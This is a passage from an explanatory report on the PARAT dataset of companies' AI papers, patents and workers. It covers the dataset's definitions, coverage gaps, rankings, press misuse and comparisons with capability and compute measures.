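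CSET has since moved away from counting AI workers by occupation. In April 2026, it argued that this approach overcounts by including whole occupations and also misses people who develop AI under other job titles. Its new definition covers only jobs that contribute directly to building AI systems, which includes a project manager on an AI development team but not a cloud database administrator.

In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) trained a classifier to apply this definition to job advertisements. They multiplied each occupation's share of AI development advertisements by the number of people employed in it, and estimated that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers. CSET's earlier occupation-based definition gave nearly 28 million. That definition was much wider than PARAT's because it included non-technical occupations,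 so PARAT's numbers were not inflated nearly as much. They also found that only 52 percent of advertisements for data scientists were for AI development, compared with 94 percent for machine learning engineers. A job title like "Data Scientist" is therefore a rough guide to whether someone builds AI, and PARAT's degree condition does not distinguish data scientists who do from those who don't.

### Staff, hiring and vacancies

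PARAT's worker count covered people whose public profiles named the company as their employer. The Emerging Technology Observatory sometimes called it a measure of "hiring" or "job postings", but it measured neither. A company with a hiring freeze might advertise no jobs and still have 1,000 AI workers in PARAT. The count also cannot show how many people a company hired in a year, because new staff may have replaced people who left.

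The underlying LinkedIn data seem reasonably representative across industries in the United States. Gehlhaus and colleagues found that finance employed about 11 percent of technical workers in both the LinkedIn data and official statistics. Manufacturing employed 8 percent in the LinkedIn data and 7 percent in official statistics. They did not test other countries, where coverage is much weaker.

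### Amazon and Alibaba

In December 2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory counted 4,026 AI papers and 15,009 AI workers at Amazon. Alibaba, a Chinese company that also combines online shopping with cloud computing, had slightly more papers, 4,316, but only 409 AI workers. The table gives both counts for the ten companies with the most AI papers, and the number of AI workers per 100 papers.

| Company | AI papers (ten years) | AI workers | Tech Team 1 | AI workers per 100 papers |
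|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4,026 | 15,009 | 134,139 | 373 |
| IBM | 7,978 | 6,536 | 120,809 | 82 |
| Meta | 3,032 | 1,902 | 13,309 | 63 |
| Alphabet | 11,213 | 5,924 | 89,655 | 53 |
| Microsoft | 10,706 | 5,598 | 108,641 | 52 |
| Intel | 3,038 | 1,240 | 28,037 | 41 |
| Tencent | 4,915 | 1,010 | 6,457 | 21 |
| Huawei | 4,892 | 991 | 20,186 | 20 |
| Samsung | 3,534 | 659 | 10,407 | 19 |
| Alibaba | 4,316 | 409 | 2,103 | 9 |

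All six American companies have a higher ratio than all four Asian ones, most likely because LinkedIn covers American workers better. China blocks the site, apart from a local version that operated from 2021 to 2023. Some Chinese profiles may also be out of date, since people who joined the local version could not keep using it after it closed. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) told users to treat all worker data from outside the United States with "extreme caution". South Korea is not on ETO's list of countries that block LinkedIn, but Samsung's page also had a warning, because the site is less popular in many countries than in the United States.

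The Tech Team 1 figures support this explanation. PARAT found 2,103 technical staff at Alibaba, which is implausibly few for a company with a large cloud business. Of those, 19 percent were AI workers, compared with 11 percent at Amazon. The data is missing profiles of Alibaba's technical staff in general, including its AI specialists.

Weak coverage probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Amazon has 37 times as many AI workers as Alibaba, but it also has far more AI workers per paper than the other five American companies, which have between 41 and 82 per 100 papers. At those ratios, Alibaba would have roughly 1,800 to 3,500 AI workers, and Amazon would still have four to nine times as many. Amazon may employ many data scientists who work on products and logistics and never publish.

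The ratio is useful for spotting odd figures like these, but it does not measure how productive researchers are, because papers are summed over ten years while workers are counted at one date. A researcher who wrote 20 papers at Alibaba and left in 2020 adds 20 to the paper count and nothing to the worker count, while someone who joined Amazon in 2024 may add one worker and no papers. A company that recently expanded will therefore have more workers relative to its papers than one that recently cut staff.

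### Worker counts that stopped in 2024

The Emerging Technology Observatory kept updating its paper and patent data until October 2025, but the worker figure is from late 2024, so a company's row in the archive combines figures from different times. The paper total runs to 2025, with gaps in the latest years, and the patent total has larger gaps that begin earlier.

ETO's documentation still describes the worker counts as "roughly current", which was true only while ETO was updating them. If a company doubled its AI staff in 2025, the archive still shows its old worker count, even though it may already include the company's new papers from that year. The version of 18 July 2024 on Zenodo is better for comparing papers with workers because it dates from before the worker updates stopped.

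## What the counts say about companies' AI capacity

Papers, patents and workers are signs of activity, the AI work a company does. Activity differs from both capacity, which is the people, knowledge, computing power and money a company can apply to AI, and capability, which is what its AI systems can do. If a company installs 100,000 new AI chips, its capacity rises at once, but none of PARAT's counts change. If it then trains a poor model on them, it has capacity without much capability.

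PARAT covered only part of companies' AI capacity. It counted workers, and its paper and patent counts gave indirect evidence of knowledge, but it had no data on computing power or money. In its documentation, the Emerging Technology Observatory listed revenue from AI products and the use of computing capacity among the indicators missing from the dataset.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) warned in its guide to PARAT that the tool "isn't an overall ranking system". ETO said that a company's counts could illustrate its AI capabilities, but that PARAT alone could not show whether one company was more capable or innovative than another, because it left out too many companies and measures. ETO also took no position on which measures mattered most.

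### The December 2024 rankings

Ranking the companies overall requires deciding which measures matter most. The table shows the Emerging Technology Observatory's figures for the ten companies with the most AI papers, and each company's rank among all 691.

| Company | AI papers | Rank | AI patents filed | Rank | Rank for AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 11,213 | 1 | 4,387 | 6 | 5 |
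| Microsoft | 10,706 | 2 | 4,146 | 7 | 6 |
| IBM | 7,978 | 3 | 9,135 | 3 | 4 |
| Tencent | 4,915 | 4 | 10,493 | 2 | 38 |
| Huawei | 4,892 | 5 | 4,813 | 5 | 40 |
| Alibaba | 4,316 | 6 | 2,164 | 15 | 118 |
| Amazon | 4,026 | 7 | 1,988 | 17 | 1 |
| Samsung | 3,534 | 8 | 7,228 | 4 | 75 |
| Intel | 3,038 | 9 | 2,191 | 14 | 29 |
| Meta | 3,032 | 10 | 1,072 | 27 | 18 |

Averaging the three ranks puts IBM first at 3.3, ahead of Alphabet at 4 and Microsoft at 5. No company outside the table could beat IBM, since any company ranked eleventh or lower for papers would average at least 4.7. If papers count double, IBM and Alphabet tie at 3.25, and if they count triple, Alphabet comes first. The data provide no basis for choosing among these weightings.

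The company with the most patents is missing from the table because it was not in the top ten for papers. It was almost certainly Baidu, the Chinese search company, which had led the patent ranking a few months earlier.

### How others used the data

*Nature* reported on PARAT's figures that August in Gibney's *These AI firms publish the world's most highly cited work* (2024). According to a summary by CSET, Alphabet and Microsoft led in highly cited AI research, Baidu and Tencent in patent filings, and Amazon and Accenture in AI jobs. No company led in more than one of these areas. Accenture is a consultancy, and many of its AI workers presumably build systems for clients, so its place in the ranking is weak evidence about any AI systems of its own.

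*Samsung Electronics Ranks 14th Globally in Highly Cited AI Papers*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, lists 3,374 highly cited papers for Alphabet, 2,762 for Microsoft, 1,120 for Meta, 963 for IBM and 948 for Tencent. Meta ranks third by this count but tenth for papers of all kinds. Its highly cited papers equal about 37 percent of its December total, compared with 12 percent for IBM and the usual 10 percent for AI papers. The two companies' shares are approximate because they combine two versions of the data.

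CSET's Zachary Arnold told *Nature* that Chinese companies were competitive in research quality, and that Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei stood out. PARAT's data partly supports this. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Tencent* page from mid-2024 lists 948 of the company's 4,176 AI papers, or 23 percent, as highly cited. But Cottier and colleagues had concluded a year earlier that the top Chinese laboratories trailed American ones substantially in research impact. They measured citations per author, and most Chinese companies had far fewer than Google or Microsoft. The exception was SenseTime, with 37 citations per author to Microsoft's 26. Both findings can be true, because a company with a large research staff can produce many highly cited papers even if its average author is not cited much.

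Some press coverage drew conclusions that the data could not support. Asia Business Daily counted 61 American and 21 Chinese companies among the top 100 for highly cited papers, and noted that Samsung was the only Korean one. But more than 70 percent of PARAT's companies were in the S&P 500, so most candidates for the top 100 were American. Samsung may also have been the only Korean company partly because of which Korean companies ETO had picked. The newspaper said the AI industry treats the number of papers as a key indicator of a company's research and development capabilities, but ETO had warned against inferring capability from activity.

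The coverage also mislabelled some figures. Asia Business Daily described Samsung's 6,032 AI patents as registered, but they were almost certainly filings, because Samsung ranked behind Tencent, which PARAT credited with 9,702 filings and only 3,693 grants. *Alphabet behind the wheel*, a summary on the digital policy site Digital Watch, reported that Baidu's patent applications rose 228 percent in 2020. This was probably Baidu's average yearly growth from 2017 to 2020, since PARAT averaged growth over three years and used that period for patents at the time.

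CSET also used PARAT as an ingredient in another tool. CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)* compares countries on AI research, patents and investment. To measure investment, CSET first had to decide which companies were AI companies, and it accepted any company that met at least one of three conditions:

- its description in Crunchbase matched a search for AI keywords
- Crunchbase tagged it as an artificial intelligence company
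- PARAT listed at least one AI paper, top-conference paper or AI patent for it

This was the beta version of PARAT, which CSET consulted in June 2022. ETO later advised users not to identify AI companies in this way. A single patent is a very low bar. A private logistics company that had once patented a route-planning program would have counted as an AI company, and all investment in it as AI investment. But CSET wanted a broad definition so that it would not miss companies in smaller countries, and it reported that the three conditions picked out many of the same companies. The tracker also counted investment only in privately held companies, so the many listed corporations in PARAT did not affect its investment totals.

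### Chip companies

PARAT's counts are hardest to interpret for companies that make AI chips. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips. Intel ranked ninth for AI papers and fourteenth for AI patents, while Samsung ranked eighth and fourth. But Samsung also makes phones and televisions, and its largest group of AI patents concerned personal devices, so its high patent rank is weak evidence about its chip business.

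PARAT covered the American chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm because they belonged to the S&P 500. None of them ranked in the top ten for papers, as Intel did, so each had no more than Meta's 3,032. Yet Nvidia's chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. A user who measured importance in AI hardware by papers would have ranked Intel above Nvidia.

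The dataset's "Semiconductors" column leaves out chip patents that don't involve AI, so it does not solve the problem. A patent for an AI program that finds flaws in silicon wafers could count, but a patent for a better transistor would not, even if the transistor made every AI chip faster. A company could lead the world in chip manufacturing and still have a low number in this column.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other companies, is the clearest example. Stanford HAI reported that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip and that the global supply of AI hardware depends on it. Its importance comes from factories and manufacturing skill that few others can match, which counts of AI papers and patents don't measure. The process engineers who improve the factories would not normally count as AI workers either.

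Counting research about chips instead of research about AI doesn't help much. The Emerging Technology Observatory does this in its Research Almanac, a tool that tracks research by topic and is still online. These are the companies with the most English-language papers on chip design and fabrication from 2019 to 2024:

| Company | Chip papers |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 275 |
| STMicroelectronics | 238 |
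| Intel | 154 |
| China Electronics Technology Group | 131 |
| BOE Technology | 120 |
| IBM | 111 |
| State Grid Corporation of China | 98 |
| NTT | 74 |
| ASML | 66 |
| Infineon | 61 |

TSMC and Nvidia are both absent, so neither had more than 61. State Grid, which runs an electricity network, is seventh. ASML is ninth, although it is the only manufacturer of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. ETO's *Key trends in global semiconductor research* cautions that its counts leave out patents and companies' internal research, and that this matters especially for chips. A manufacturer has good reason to keep its methods secret, because a rival could copy them and the copying would be hard to prove.

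Data like PARAT's does capture Nvidia's other AI work. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* lists Nvidia among the most prolific corporate publishers on autonomous systems and on AI in medicine. Nvidia also filed 225 patent applications worldwide on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), more than any other company, according to *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone*, a 2026 report from the patent data company IFI CLAIMS. Most of those applications are probably too recent to be in PARAT's archive because of the 18-month secrecy period.

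### Activity compared with capability

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the ten companies with the most AI papers in December 2024. Yet in November 2026, their models led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

OpenAI and Anthropic were far down PARAT's rankings. PARAT's page for OpenAI lists 166 AI papers from 2015 to 2025, which put it in 70th place, and 28 AI patents, which put it in 202nd. The page for Anthropic lists nine AI papers from 2014 to 2024, which put it in 262nd place, and no AI patents.

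Almost two years separate the December 2024 table from the benchmark results, and a company can change a great deal in that time. But the gap between activity and capability was already visible in 2023, in the study by Cottier and colleagues. They compared companies on papers and citations, as PARAT did, and also on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and how often the ten largest well-documented language models used each company's technical innovations.

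Google and Microsoft led in papers and total citations, much as they did in PARAT, but the ranking for training compute was different. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the largest known training run, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, followed by Google's PaLM 2 at 7 × 10²⁴ and Anthropic's Claude 2 at 4 × 10²⁴. Anthropic was then two years old, too new for the study's publication measures, so a 2023 ranking based only on papers would have left it out.

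The comparison of innovations helps explain how a company with few papers could advance so far. Google's innovations were the most widely adopted, and OpenAI's were adopted about a third as often. Google's included the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which other companies could build on once Google had published it. A paper therefore adds to competitors' knowledge as well as to the author's reputation, and a count of papers may be a better measure of what a company has given the field than of any advantage it holds. Computing power is harder to share than research, and OpenAI's rapid growth depended partly on a partnership with Microsoft that began in 2019.

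Part of the mismatch may also come from missing data. Cottier and colleagues got their publication data from OpenAlex, which was also one of PARAT's sources. OpenAlex had so few usable records for OpenAI that they found and labelled 82 more works by hand. PARAT also drew on other sources, including arXiv, so it may have included some of those works. Even if it missed all 82, adding them would bring OpenAI's total to only 248 papers, less than a tenth of Meta's.

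OpenAI ranked higher by citations per paper than by number of papers. Its 166 AI papers averaged 1,326 citations each, the highest average in PARAT, and 85 of them were highly cited. That average depends heavily on a few subjects. The 34 computer vision papers averaged about 5,350 citations and account for more than four fifths of the company's citations. An analyst using citations would have picked out OpenAI but not Anthropic, which had three highly cited papers and ranked 50th for citations per paper.

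A count of notable AI models is a closer measure of capability. Stanford HAI takes this count from Epoch AI, which selects models for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation rates, among other criteria. The table shows it alongside PARAT's paper counts. Those for OpenAI and Anthropic come from their PARAT pages, and the others date from December 2024.

| Company | AI papers in PARAT | Notable models, 2014–2025 |
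|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 11,213 | 191 |
| Meta | 3,032 | 86 |
| OpenAI | 166 | 59 |
| Microsoft | 10,706 | 42 |
| Alibaba | 4,316 | 25 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 13 |
| IBM | 7,978 | 10 or fewer |
| Tencent | 4,915 | 10 or fewer |

Only four of PARAT's ten leading publishers are among the 20 organisations with the most notable models. The other six are Huawei, Amazon, Samsung, Intel, IBM and Tencent. Papers and models are still somewhat related, as Alphabet leads on both. A long publication record is reasonable evidence that a company has skilled researchers, but whether they produce leading models also depends on what the company asks them to do and how much computing power it gives them.

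The number of notable models is a rough measure that counts minor and major releases equally. It would be hard to predict from Anthropic's 13 models that the company would share the lead in 2026. The count also depends partly on whether a company publishes its research, because citations can make a model notable.

The gap is even wider in research on large language models. The Emerging Technology Observatory's Research Almanac has 1,418 papers on the subject from Microsoft between 2019 and 2024, and 1,094 from Alibaba. PARAT had 40 from OpenAI over a longer period, although OpenAI made such models famous with ChatGPT.

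### Checking the patent rankings

PARAT's patent rankings agree better with outside evidence, at least for the top companies. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents* summarises a 2026 working paper by Hanming Fang and colleagues, who trained a language model to identify AI patents. In the United States, IBM and Microsoft ranked first and second in almost every branch of AI, followed by Google. In China, Tencent and Baidu led most branches. PARAT showed the same two leaders in China and also ranked IBM first among American companies, but it placed Alphabet slightly ahead of Microsoft.

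This agreement is useful because methods for identifying AI patents can be very inaccurate. Fang and colleagues found that the US patent office's AI dataset identified only 37.5 percent of true AI patents, and that almost 60 percent of the patents it labelled as AI were not AI patents. Their model identified 91 percent of true AI patents, with 97 percent precision. CSET never published error rates for PARAT's patent rules, so a similar ranking from a separate method gives some reassurance about the largest companies. It does not confirm the exact totals or the ranks of companies with few patents.

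The same study is relevant to the criticism that Chinese subsidies reward quantity over quality. Fang and colleagues measured how much a company's share price rose on the day it received a patent, after allowing for movements in the wider market. AI patents were worth more than other patents in both countries, including those held by Chinese state-owned enterprises. That supports treating granted patents as a sign of useful knowledge. However, PARAT's main column counted filings, and this method can't value rejected applications because they have no grant date.

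### Measures of computing power and money

Better sources now exist for the parts of capacity missing from PARAT. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* dataset, last updated in November 2026, covers companies' revenue, funding, staff and computing power. Another of its datasets estimates how much computing power five leading laboratories use, and a third archives job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI every day. Analysts can use the advertisements to measure recruitment, which they could not do with PARAT's worker counts.

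Anthropic looks very different in these data than it does in PARAT. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In PARAT, though, Tencent and Alibaba each had far more papers and patents than the two American companies.

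Computing power is also hard to measure. Companies have become more secretive, and Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025. When a company does not report its training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware, or from the size of the model and its training data. If Epoch lacks that information too, it may infer the compute from the model's benchmark scores. Estimates based on benchmark scores cannot show whether more computing power improves performance, because making them requires assuming that the two are linked.

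### Where PARAT was stronger

PARAT covered about 690 companies, many more than these other sources. Cottier and colleagues started with 25, and Epoch AI's figures on computing power cover five laboratories. Most of the companies in PARAT do not build large AI models. When it launched the tool, the Emerging Technology Observatory suggested using it to find out how much AI research General Motors or Procter & Gamble published, or how Walmart's AI workforce compared with Google's. Readers cannot answer such questions from lists of leading AI developers.

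ETO also took unusual care over company names. Its annotators collected names and identification codes by hand for hundreds of companies. Cottier and colleagues combined each company's different names by keyword matching, which is practical for 25 companies because an analyst can check the results. Melot and colleagues included ETO's codes in the public files, so a researcher can link a company in PARAT to its records in other databases without repeating the work. Someone studying computing budgets, for example, could add them to the table as a column.

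Having several measures together made unusual companies easier to spot. Amazon ranked seventeenth by patents but had the most AI workers, so an analyst might ask what those workers were doing. ETO suggested searching for companies with many AI patents and few papers, which might be developing products without publishing the research behind them. Researchers can also download the data for free and choose their own weights or drop a measure they distrust.

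The data work best for comparing large American companies that don't sell AI models. PARAT covered the whole S&P 500 as of May 2024, and LinkedIn represents American workers relatively well. An analyst could use the archive to answer questions about activity itself, such as whether banks or drug companies employed more AI workers in late 2024, or which retailers had filed AI patents.
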